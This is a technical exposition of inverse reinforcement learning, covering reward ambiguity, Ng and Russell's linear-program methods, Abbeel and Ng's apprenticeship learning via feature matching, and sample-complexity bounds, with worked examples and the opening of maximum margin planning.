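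A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can supply the missing information. An expert with γ = 0 cares only about the immediate reward. If that expert chooses each action half the time, the trips to A and B must give the same immediate reward. The first expert's nine-to-one preference for B must then come entirely from future rewards. The value of B must be about 2.4 higher than the value of A, and this determines every reward except for the constant.

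Sufficiently different transition probabilities can have the same effect. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may still be sensitive to small errors in the estimated odds. The two experts must also have exactly the same reward, which would be hard to check with people.

These results concern identifying the reward itself. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that experience in several environments can guarantee transfer without full identification, if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent. In 2017, Amin, Jiang and Singh took a more practical approach, in which a learner acts for a person in one task after another and the person gives a demonstration whenever the learner does something surprisingly bad. The goal is to keep the number of surprises low, which is sensible if the learner does not need to know exactly what the person wants.

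It can also help to have a teacher compare short pieces of behavior, including single moves. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons determine the reward of every move that can occur, if the teacher's mistakes follow a known formula and the learner has unlimited data. In this idealized case, comparisons are much more informative than demonstrations. The result depends heavily on the formula, because the learner uses it to infer the difference between two rewards from the rate of mistakes.

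### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has found similar limits in new settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers continuous states and actions. For an entropy-maximizing expert with fixed dynamics and a fixed distribution of starting states, all of the ambiguity comes from shaping and events that never happen. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds a similar limit when a second player responds to the first. The second player's reward can be impossible to recover from watching one fixed pair of policies, so the learner settles for a reward that produces nearly the same responses.

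Another approach is to accept the ambiguity and choose one reward by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a constraint to select one of the rewards that give the same behavior. A related assumption in economics, which Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, fixes the reward of one action in every state. In the two-state example, this supplies the two missing numbers. It recovers the true reward if those numbers are correct. If they were chosen only for convenience, the resulting reward still fits the behavior but has the same problems as any other wrong reward.

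Whether a learned reward transfers depends on which environments it was learned in, as well as how many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a case where a reward learned in one environment works in a second, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback. The effect also appeared across 200 randomly sampled layouts.

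Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it observes the expert. In a driving simulator, for example, road conditions are easy to change, but each demonstration takes a skilled driver's time. The learner first observes the expert in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to provide the most new information. It measures this information by calculating how much the best policy would change if the reward changed slightly. No number of demonstrations can reveal a change in the reward that would not affect the best policy in any available environment.

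After n rounds, the loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In an environment outside the set, the loss shrinks at the same rate, but some error may remain permanently. In experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the expert's temperature, meaning how randomly the expert acts. If the assumed temperature is wrong, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the assumed ideal. In 2000, Ng and Russell studied a harder case, with a single environment and an expert who never made a mistake, so they needed a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the expert's behavior.

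## How did the first algorithms pick a reward?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by choosing a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal and separates it as widely as possible from worse policies. The abstract calls this kind of rule a natural heuristic, but the expert's behavior does not show that the reward it selects is the true one.

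The paper applies the rule to three situations. In the first, the learner knows the expert's whole policy and can list every state. In the second, it knows the policy, but there are too many states to list. In the third, it has only a set of recorded demonstrations.

### A known policy and a finite list of states

A simpler rule would accept only rewards under which the expert's policy is the only best policy. This excludes the zero reward, but Skanda Vaidyanath explains in a review of the paper that it doesn't help much, because rewards arbitrarily close to zero still pass. In the two-state example, where the expert always goes to B, the reward (0, 0.000001) would be acceptable.

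Ng and Russell instead measured how much the expert would lose by taking the second-best action once and then returning to the policy. They added up this loss over all states and looked for the reward that makes the sum largest. The full program, as Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is to choose R so as to maximize

Σₛ minₐ [(P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

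subject to

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every state s.

Here P_a(s) is the row of the transition table for state s, and the minimum is over the actions the expert did not choose. The first constraint is the optimality condition, which Ng and Russell proved, and they chose the rest of the formulation.

The bound R_max is there because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the gaps by ten. Without it, the objective could grow forever and the program would have no solution.

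The last term of the objective subtracts λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. Ng and Russell regarded small rewards as simpler and preferred them, other things being equal. Because the penalty per unit of reward is constant, a state gets a reward of exactly zero if a unit of reward there would widen the gaps by less than λ. A large enough λ therefore leaves only a few states with any reward. Penalizing the square of each reward would instead leave most states with some reward, because the penalty on a small reward would be almost zero.

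The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but a standard trick replaces them with helper variables. For each state, one helper variable may not exceed any of the gaps, so maximizing it makes it equal to the smallest gap. A second helper variable replaces the absolute value in a similar way. The result is an ordinary linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

The problem is also convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025), most later formulations of inverse reinforcement learning are not convex.

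### What the program returns

In the two-state example, the gap is R(B) − R(A) in both states. With rewards between −1 and 1, the objective is

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

Raising R(B) from zero by one unit adds 2 to the objective and subtracts λ, and so does lowering R(A) by one unit. If λ is below 2, both changes increase the objective, and the program returns (−1, 1). If λ is above 2, both changes decrease it, and the program returns (0, 0), the degenerate reward that the margin was supposed to exclude.

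The program gives (−1, 1) whether the true reward was (0, 1) or (0.9, 1), because the bound sets the size of the difference between the two states' rewards. With only two states, this does not make the behavior worse.

The choice matters in the three-state version, where the expert could also go to C. The second-best destination is now whichever of A and C has the higher reward, so the objective becomes

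3(R(B) − max(R(A), R(C))) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)| + |R(C)|).

Raising R(B) by one unit still costs only λ, and it adds 3. But the program can gain 3 from the other states only by lowering A and C together, which costs 2λ. The rewards for A, B and C therefore depend on λ as follows:

| λ | Reward returned |
|---|---|
| below 1.5 | (−1, 1, −1) |
| between 1.5 and 3 | (0, 1, 0) |
| above 3 | (0, 0, 0) |

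If the true reward is (0, 1, 0), the middle row recovers it exactly. If the true reward is (0, 1, 0.9), the expert behaves the same way, so the program returns the same answer, which is wrong about C. A robot using that answer would have no reason to choose C over A if someone locked B.

The jump to zero happens in general. Fischer describes a threshold λ₀ above which the best reward is zero everywhere, and below which it stays a definite distance from zero. He recommends a λ just under λ₀ because it gives the simplest reward that still explains something. In the three-state case, that reward is the middle row. The two-state case has no middle row, and even a λ of 1.99 gives (−1, 1). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* analyzes how to choose λ for the sparsest reward that is not zero, and comes with software that tunes λ automatically.

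Separation can also be measured in other ways. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, teaches a version that adds up the gaps between the expert's action and all the others, instead of using only the gap to the second-best. A reward can score well on that measure by making a few terrible actions look even worse, while the second-best action stays close to the expert's. This does not raise the score in Ng and Russell's version. However, Ng and Russell's version counts every state equally, so a state the expert almost never enters affects the reward as much as one the expert enters every day.

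### Too many states to list

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a learner cannot include a constraint for each state. The second algorithm instead draws a large but finite sample of states and checks the expert's action only in those. Its reward is a weighted sum of known features, with each weight between −1 and 1. The learner estimates the discounted total of each feature under the expert's policy once, which leaves only the weights unknown.

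Features create a further difficulty. Perhaps no combination of them makes the expert's policy optimal, apart from the zero reward. If the program insisted on optimality, zero would then be the only answer left. Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations and charged for them. Let x be the amount by which the expected value of the next state is higher after the expert's action than after another action. The program replaces x with

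p(x) = x if x is at least 0, and p(x) = 2x if x is negative,

takes the smallest result among the other actions in each sampled state, and maximizes the sum over the sample. Fischer notes that the authors chose the factor of 2 heuristically. There is no λ in this program.

The factor of 2 can change which reward the program returns. Suppose a driver's reward has a single feature, being in the middle lane, and there are ten sampled states with one alternative action in each. With a weight of 1, the driver's action scores 1 more than the alternative in seven states and 1 less in the other three, where the driver is leaving the lane for an exit. The total is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so the program returns a weight of 1, which implies that the driver likes the middle lane. If the split were six and four, a weight of 1 would total 6 − 2 × 4 = −2, and a weight of −1 would total 4 − 2 × 6 = −8. The program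 would therefore return a weight of zero, which is the degenerate reward. With a factor of 1, it would return a weight of 1 in both cases.

### Recordings only

The third algorithm is for a learner that has recordings of the expert but not the expert's policy. The Gradient describes these recordings as including the rewards the expert received, but that cannot be right, since the learner is trying to find those rewards.

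The algorithm can no longer look up what the expert would do in an arbitrary state, so it compares whole policies from the starting state. It estimates the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the recordings, and estimates those of any other policy by simulating it. It also needs a way to find the best policy for any given reward.

The procedure starts with a randomly chosen policy and then repeats three steps:

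1. Find the weights, each between −1 and 1, that maximize the sum of p(expert's value − other policy's value) over all the policies collected so far.
2. Find the best policy under the resulting reward.
3. Add that policy to the collection.

The driver behind the slow truck can serve as an example. Suppose that only three ways of driving are possible, with the following discounted totals at γ = 0.9:

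| Way of driving | Collisions | Middle lane | Full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: wait two steps for a gap, then overtake | 0 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| Stay behind the truck | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ram through the traffic | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the starting policy is to stay behind the truck. The expert spends less time in the middle lane and more at full speed, so the program gives the lane a weight of −1 and speed a weight of 1. Neither policy has any collisions, so comparing them provides no information about collisions, and the program might leave the collision weight at 0. Under this reward, the expert's driving is worth 6.2 and ramming is worth 10, so the second step produces a car that rams.

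The program can now compare the expert's driving with the new policy. In the next round, it gives collisions a weight of −1, which lowers the value of ramming to 5. The expert's driving is now the best of the three policies, and the learner has found it.

In the earlier example, though, the driver's true weight for the middle lane was 0.05. The learned weight is −1, so even its sign is wrong. The error makes no difference behind the truck, but on an empty road where the car could reach full speed in any lane, the real driver would use the middle lane and the learner would avoid it.

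The loop yields a policy as well as a reward, as Mario Martin notes in his lecture slides, so it can also be used for apprenticeship learning. It takes a lot of computation because every round requires solving a complete forward problem and simulating the result. It also has no fixed stopping point, so the user stops when the reward seems satisfactory. Parr judges the algorithm "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng kept the loop, replaced the linear program with a quadratic one, and proved a limit on the number of rounds.

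### Three small experiments

Ng and Russell tested each algorithm on a small simulated problem with a known true reward. Shaz-5 describes and reimplements the three designs in a public code repository, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*.

The first test problem is a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left corner and tries to reach the upper-right square, where the task ends. It can move in four directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only the goal square has a reward. The learner knows the agent's policy and the probabilities of where each move leads, and has to find the reward for each of the 25 squares. The Gradient reproduces results from the original paper in which the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ increases. Shaz-5 ran the method on a trained agent's policy and closely approximated the true reward.

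This test suits the method unusually well because the true reward is zero in 24 of the 25 squares, which is the pattern the penalty favors. As the three-state example shows, the same penalty would give the wrong answer for an expert with a strong second choice, so success on the grid is weak evidence that the method can recover rewards spread over many states.

The second problem is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous, and the true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives. Ng and Russell divided the states into a 120-by-120 table to model the car's movement, and applied the linear program to about 5,000 states. The learned reward could depend only on position, through 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped features. According to Shaz-5, it captured the structure of the true reward. This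 result is more informative than the one on the grid because a penalty at every step is not a sparse reward, but the designers still helped the learner by excluding velocity from the reward.

The third problem used a continuous square with sides of length 1 instead of a grid. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in the corner region where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. The agent can stay in that corner and keep collecting the reward. The learner had only sampled trajectories, and its features were two-dimensional bell shapes. Shaz-5 describes the solutions as reasonable, which is much less precise than a measured error.

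None of the demonstrations in these experiments came from people. The experiments show that the algorithms can work when the expert is optimal and the model is correct, and the results were easy to check because the true reward was known. Martin notes that when the true reward is unknown, a learned reward can be judged only indirectly, by the behavior it produces, which requires solving the forward problem again.

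### The limits that Ng and Russell named

Mittal (2023) lists the questions that the paper leaves open, including one about shaping. A reward of 1 in a single corner is simple to write down, but a reinforcement learning program may take a long time to find the corner and learn anything. Shaping rewards, which are small rewards along the way, would speed up learning. Ng and Russell therefore wanted a way to recover rewards that are easy to learn from, but their own penalty removes these small rewards.

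They also asked about experts who cannot observe the full state of their environment. Such an expert may act on a guess, and a learner that sees more than the expert did could mistake the result for a preference. Their list also included the ambiguity itself, under the name "identifiability".

The remaining questions concern noise in the learner's observations and in the expert's choices, neither of which the first algorithm allows for. Suppose the two-state expert wants to be in B and correctly goes there from A, but then always returns to A out of habit. Going to B is optimal only if B is worth at least as much as A, and returning is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B. Both conditions hold only when the two rewards are equal, which rules out any reward that reflects the expert's preference for B. With any positive λ, the program returns zero for both states. Ng and Russell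 suggested that, where behavior is far from optimal, a learner might look for "locally consistent" rewards, each of which explains what the expert does in one region of the state space.

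## Can a learner match an expert without knowing the reward?

A learner can match an expert without knowing the reward if that reward is a weighted sum of features the learner also has. Ng and Russell had looked for a reward that would explain the expert's behavior, but many rewards did, so they needed a heuristic to choose one. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng instead had the learner try to match the expert on every feature, such as time spent in the middle lane and number of collisions. A learner that succeeds gets the same reward as the expert whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to find the right ones.

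### Why equal features mean equal returns

Abbeel and Ng scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1. They also assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so no single step can earn more than 1. The expected return of a policy π is then

E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

The weights are the same at every step of every drive, so they factor out of the average, leaving the feature expectations μ(π).

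Now suppose that the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product w·x of two vectors is never larger than the length of w times the length of x. So the two returns differ by

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε,

because the length of w cannot exceed the sum of its absolute values. The inequality holds for every allowed w, including the expert's.

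The driver who waits two steps and then overtakes the slow truck had totals of 0 for collisions, 1.9 for the middle lane and 8.1 for full speed. A learner with totals of 0, 2.2 and 7.7 is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 away, so its return is within 0.5 of the driver's under any weights. Under the weights from that example (−0.8, 0.05 and 0.15), the driver earns 1.31 and the learner 1.265, a difference of only 0.045.

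Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the limit can be tighter. Since the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the worst case puts all the weight on the feature where the two totals differ most. Here that feature is full speed, and the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A learner that knows nothing about the weights must therefore match every feature, because an expert who cared only about a feature the learner missed would lose the full difference.

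The learner estimates μ_E by averaging over the recordings, as in Ng and Russell's third algorithm. Because the features depend only on the state, the recordings don't need to include the expert's actions, which behavioral cloning requires.

Sometimes none of the policies the learner has found matches the expert's feature expectations on its own. Abbeel and Ng therefore allow mixed policies, which pick one of several policies at random at the start of a drive and follow it to the end. A mixed policy's feature expectations are the average of those of its component policies, weighted by the probability of picking each one.

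### The max-margin method

The learner now needs a way to find a matching policy without trying them all. Abbeel and Ng's main algorithm builds up a collection:

1. Choose any policy, simulate it, and note its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, forming a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
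4. Otherwise, find the best policy under those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Written out, step 2 is to maximize t subject to

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ⁽ʲ⁾ + t for every policy j in the collection, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

This resembles Ng and Russell's third algorithm, but it uses only the expert's smallest lead over any of the policies instead of the sum of the leads. It also limits the length of the weight vector instead of each weight separately. That limit is not linear, so step 2 becomes a quadratic program, which standard software also solves.

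Step 2 is a problem researchers already knew from support vector machines, which separate two groups of points with the plane that leaves the widest gap between them. Here one group is the expert's feature expectations and the other is those of the collected policies. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, describes the "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner. Step 4 searches for a policy that the classifier would misclassify as the expert, and the loop ends when no weighted sum of the features separates the expert from the collected policies by more than ε.

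When the loop stops, every allowed set of weights has at least one policy in the collection that earns within ε of the expert. But that policy may differ from one set of weights to another, and the learner still doesn't know the weights. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. A person can examine the policies and pick one that looks acceptable. If there are k features, Carathéodory's theorem, a result from geometry, means that examining k + 1 policies is enough. Alternatively, a second quadratic program finds the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's, and that mixture earns within ε of the expert under every allowed set of weights.

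### The projection method

A simpler version needs no quadratic program. It keeps only one mixture, with feature expectations μ̄, and improves it step by step:

1. Set the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄, the direction from the mixture to the expert.
2. Find the best policy under those weights, and call its feature expectations μ_new.
3. Draw the line from μ̄ to μ_new, and move μ̄ to the point on it nearest the expert.
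4. Stop if the remaining distance is at most ε. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, restate the method so that it also keeps track of the mixture. Step 3 moves a fraction

α = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖²

of the way along the line, so the updated mixture follows the new policy with probability α and the old mixture otherwise.

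In an invented example with two features, matching the expert takes a single step. The features are time in the left lane and time in the right lane, scaled so that a whole drive in one lane counts as 1. The learner can only stay left, with totals (1, 0), or stay right, with totals (0, 1). The expert's totals are (0.3, 0.7).

If the learner starts with the left lane, the weights are (0.3, 0.7) − (1, 0) = (−0.7, 0.7). Under these, staying right is worth 0.7 and staying left −0.7, so staying right is the best policy. The line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has the direction (−1, 1), and

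α = (−1, 1)·(−0.7, 0.7) / 2 = 1.4 / 2 = 0.7.

The mixture moves to (1, 0) + 0.7 × (−1, 1) = (0.3, 0.7), the same point as the expert. The learner stays left on 30% of its drives and right on the other 70%.

The learner has matched the expert perfectly but has learned almost nothing about the expert's reward. The next weights would be (0.3, 0.7) − (0.3, 0.7) = (0, 0), the degenerate reward. The earlier weights of (−0.7, 0.7) don't explain the expert either, since they make any time in the left lane a mistake. The max-margin method is no more informative, because the expert does at least as well as both policies only when the weights are equal, and equal weights give every policy the same value.

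The length of w is the distance between the mixture and the expert, so the reward shrinks to zero as the match improves. A positive weight means that the mixture so far has less of a feature than the expert does, which does not necessarily mean that the expert likes the feature. Ng and Russell treated a zero reward as a failure, but for this learner it means that the mixture has matched the expert.

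The mixture can still behave quite differently from the expert. For example, the learner might never change lanes even though the expert does on every drive. Both score the same on any weighted sum of the two features, so the learner does as well as the expert if the true reward is such a sum. Zahavy and colleagues cite a 2008 theorem that any mixture can be converted into a single policy with the same feature expectations. In each state, the single policy takes each action with a probability proportional to how often the mixture takes it there, with later visits given less weight. In the example, this policy would choose a lane at random on entering the highway and then stay in it, so it still wouldn't change lanes as the expert does.

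### How many rounds?

A learner that had to list every deterministic policy would never finish. With four actions and 16,384 states, the size of the grid in one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, there are 4^16,384 of them, a number almost 10,000 digits long. Their first theorem shows that both methods stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)) )

rounds. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

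The proof uses a right triangle to bound the distance left after each round. Let d be the distance from the current mixture to the expert. The new policy is the best one available in the expert's direction, so it must lie at least as far in that direction as the expert does. In the worst case, it is level with the expert but off to one side, at a distance D from the expert. The old mixture, the expert and the new policy then form a triangle with its right angle at the expert. The nearest point to the expert on the line between the old mixture and the new policy is dD/√(d² + D²) away. If d is 3 and D is 4, one round reduces the distance from 3 to 2.4.

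Progress slows as the mixture gets closer to the expert. With d at 0.1 and D still at 4, the distance falls by only about 0.03%. D can be as large as √k/(1 − γ), so the guaranteed improvement per round can be tiny. For 15 features and an ε equal to a tenth of the highest possible return, the inequality in the proof gives an upper limit of about 11,000 rounds, while Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiment for 30 rounds.

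Zahavy and colleagues explain the slow finish by showing that the projection method is a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 technique for minimizing a function over a convex set. The known analysis of that algorithm removes the logarithm from the limit on the number of rounds. They also add steps that take probability away from policies that no longer help the mixture. With these steps, the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², so each extra digit of accuracy requires a fixed number of additional rounds instead of multiplying the total by a hundred.

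### How many recordings?

So far the learner has known μ_E exactly. In practice it has an average over m recordings, which may even lie outside the set of totals that any policy can reach. Abbeel and Ng's second theorem gives a number of recordings that is always enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy earns no less than the expert's return minus ε if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

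The quantity ε(1 − γ) is the allowed error as a fraction of the highest possible return. For k = 15, an error of a tenth and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives

m ≥ 30 / 0.01 × log 600 ≈ 3,000 × 6.4 ≈ 19,200 recordings.

Halving the error would require four times as many recordings. The driving experiment had 15 features and used one recording for each style of driving. With one recording, the formula allows an error almost 14 times the highest possible return. Two policies cannot differ by more than the highest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. With 15 features, the guarantee becomes meaningful only at about 190 recordings.

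Later researchers also found these limits loose on small grids. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates that Abbeel and Ng's formula requires 64,963 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learner loses at most half as much as a random policy would. Guaranteeing at most a tenth as much requires 1,624,056. Brown and Niekum tested a later formula of the same type on policies from the projection method. The formula needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee a result that their own method, which assigns probabilities to rewards, could support with one demonstration. They call such limits "too loose to be useful in practice".

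The algorithm may need less data than this loose limit, because the proof has to cover the most erratic expert possible, and a real one may drive much the same way every time. But without the theorem there is little reason to trust an average taken from one recording. *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) reports that the learned policy's quality is highly sensitive to errors in the estimated feature totals when the demonstrations cover only a small part of a large state space.

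### A grid with 64 regions

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithms on simulated grids of 128 by 128 cells, where a move failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. They divided each grid into 64 square regions and gave the learner one feature per region, which recorded whether the agent was in that region. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward, so a typical grid had six or seven rewarded regions. The expert followed the optimal policy.

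With μ_E known exactly, the two methods approached the expert at similar speeds over 30 rounds, and the projection method was slightly faster. The more interesting test varied the number of recordings, from one to 100,000, and compared the learner with three simpler ones:

- One copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere.
- One chose actions in each region with the frequencies that the expert had shown there.
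- One always took the expert's most common action in the region.

The apprenticeship learner needed only a few recordings of the expert to come close to the expert's performance, far fewer than the other methods. The two methods that worked by region could generalize, so they did better at first than the one that copied the expert cell by cell. But they never reached the expert's level, because a single rule for a region of 256 cells was too crude. The apprenticeship learner needed even fewer recordings when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions carried a reward, though not how much.

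The result supports the claim that a short reward is easier to learn than a long policy. The formula for m would have required about 100,000 recordings here for an error of a tenth, so the result also confirms that the limit is pessimistic. But the comparison favored the apprenticeship learner. It had a correct model of how every move worked, could compute an exact optimal policy for any reward, and used features that matched the true reward perfectly, while the cell-by-cell copier had only the recordings. Abbeel and Ng also scored their learner by the best policy in its collection, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward.

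### Five ways to drive

The second experiment had no true reward. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learner tried to reproduce each one. The car traveled at a fixed 25 meters per second, faster than all other traffic, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. The driver could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Five features recorded the car's position across the road, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane.

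The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. A third kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid cars. A fourth drove off the road on the right and came back onto it to hit cars. The fifth drove in the middle lane and ignored everyone else.

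After 30 rounds for each style, Abbeel and Ng chose a policy "by inspection". They judged by eye that the learner had reproduced all five styles, and they published videos of the results. The table below gives their figures for six of the features in the nice and nasty styles. The first two columns under each style show shares of driving time.

| Feature | Nice: driver | Nice: learner | Nice: weight | Nasty: driver | Nasty: learner | Nasty: weight |
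|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0% | under 0.1% | −0.077 | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Off the road, left | 0% | under 0.1% | −0.044 | 0% | 0% | −0.110 |
| Left lane | 13.3% | 9.0% | 0.008 | 6.3% | 10.5% | 0.009 |
| Middle lane | 20.3% | 22.9% | 0.008 | 46.7% | 32.0% | 0.049 |
| Right lane | 59.8% | 60.4% | 0.032 | 47.0% | 57.6% | 0.058 |
| Off the road, right | 6.6% | 7.6% | −0.004 | 0% | 0% | −0.006 |

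The weights on collisions have the expected signs, and the nice driver's favorite lane has the highest weight. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although their theory doesn't guarantee this.

Some of the weights fit the intended preferences poorly. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but the two have nearly the same weight. The penalty for leaving the road is about twelve times as large on the left as on the right, although the description of the style doesn't distinguish the two sides. The driver spent 6.6% of the time off the road on the right and none on the left, so this difference may come from the particular two minutes that the learner saw. The nasty driver had no stated interest in lanes, yet the reward favors the right and middle ones.

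The learner also matched nasty driving only roughly. It spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the driver's 46.7%, and hit other cars slightly more often. The learner's policies here are single policies picked by a person, so the theorem about the closest mixture doesn't cover them.

Two of the other styles give better evidence that the weights can reflect a driver's intentions. The driver who came back onto the road to hit cars and the one who ignored traffic in the middle lane both spent 6% of the time in collisions. The collision weight is 0.108 for the driver who hit cars on purpose, the largest of the six weights. It is 0.009 for the middle-lane driver, about a hundredth of the weight on the middle lane. The learner could distinguish the two despite their equal collision rates because it took into account that a driver in the middle lane hits cars without trying, while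 a driver who is off the road has to steer into them.

The experiment is still a demonstration rather than a measurement, because the only judges of success were the two people who designed the test, one of whom was also the driver. By choosing the final policies, they also supplied some of the knowledge of good driving that the learner was supposed to get from the recordings. Abbeel and Ng later applied apprenticeship learning to real helicopters, where failure was easier to recognize.

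### Where the guarantee stops

The argument that equal features imply equal returns fails if the learner lacks a feature on which the reward depends. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five cells in a row, whose rewards from left to right are in the proportions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert starts in a random cell, goes to the right-hand end, and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. The learner can observe only whether the agent is in the middle cell.

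A policy that goes to the left-hand end and moves back and forth there passes through the middle cell as often and as early as the expert's policy. The learner therefore cannot distinguish the two, even with more recordings. Once they arrive, however, the expert averages a reward of 0.75 per step and the other policy averages −0.75. Haug and colleagues show that the loss is at most the distance between the two policies' true feature expectations, multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the true reward the learner's features leave out. In this example the number is 1 because the learner's only feature carries no reward.

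The method also assumes the learner can find the best policy for any reward weights. Abbeel and Ng say that a nearly optimal policy causes no special difficulty, but Christiano's post describes a video game in which the learner falls further short. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the program cannot learn to do. Collecting stars then most clearly distinguishes the human from the program, so the weights reward it. The program may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Christiano suggests that the player look at the weights, then demonstrate again without collecting stars.

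Guarding against every possible reward creates another difficulty. Brown and Niekum simulated a highway and recorded one drive in which the car changed lanes at random and never hit anything. They ranked three other policies by the largest difference between each one's feature totals and those of the recording. A safe policy that preferred the right lane came last, behind a policy that tried to hit other cars but used the lanes in much the same proportions as the recorded driver. Collisions take up little time compared with lane use, so they barely affected the comparison. The guarantee still held, since the safe policy would be the worst if the expert cared only about lanes. Hardly anyone who had watched the drive would believe that, but a learner that does not guess the reward has to allow for it.

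Matching the expert also limits how well the learner can do. Christiano argues that the method can never outperform the expert and will copy every quirk that affects a weighted sum of the features. Abbeel and Ng instead describe the result as "comparable to or better than" the expert's. Both can be right, depending on whether the learner ends with a mixture of policies or a single one. The closest mixture performs within ε of the expert, so it can be better by at most ε, but a single policy from the collection can be much better. If the expert in the two-lane example cares only about the right lane, always staying right earns 1, while the expert and the mixture both earn 0.7. The learner found that policy in its first round. But if the expert cares only about the left lane, the same policy earns 0, and the recordings don't show which lane the expert cares about.

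The limit does no harm when the expert is already optimal. But if the expert hits another car during a two-minute demonstration, the learner will try to match that number of collisions.

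## What if the expert is imperfect or the features are wrong?

Feature matching copies an expert's mistakes as well as their skill, and its guarantee depends on having the right features. Between 2006 and 2010, researchers developed methods that relied less on a perfect expert or the right features. Maximum margin planning allowed suboptimal demonstrations with a penalty, and a game-theoretic method used prior knowledge about the features to outperform the expert. Other methods constructed features that the designer had not supplied.

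### Maximum margin planning

The software of an outdoor robot often includes a perception system, which measures terrain features such as slope and vegetation, and a planner, which finds the lowest-cost path across a cost map, a grid with a cost for entering each cell. Engineers usually hand-tuned the rules that turn measurements into costs. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted to learn these rules from example paths instead.

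This learner receives examples from several maps, with different starting points and destinations, and has to plan sensible paths on new maps, whereas Abbeel and Ng's learner worked in one environment. It looks for costs that lead a planner to choose paths similar to the teacher's, without assuming that the teacher is minimizing a cost.

The cost of a cell is a weighted sum of its features. For example i, let μ record how often a path enters each cell, and let F_i be the table of the cells' features, so that the whole path costs w·F_iμ. The teacher's path is μ_i. Each path also has a loss, l_i·μ, which in the simplest case counts its cells that are not on the teacher's path. The learner looks for weights that satisfy

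w·F_iμ_i ≤ w·F_iμ − l_i·μ + ζ_i for every path μ.

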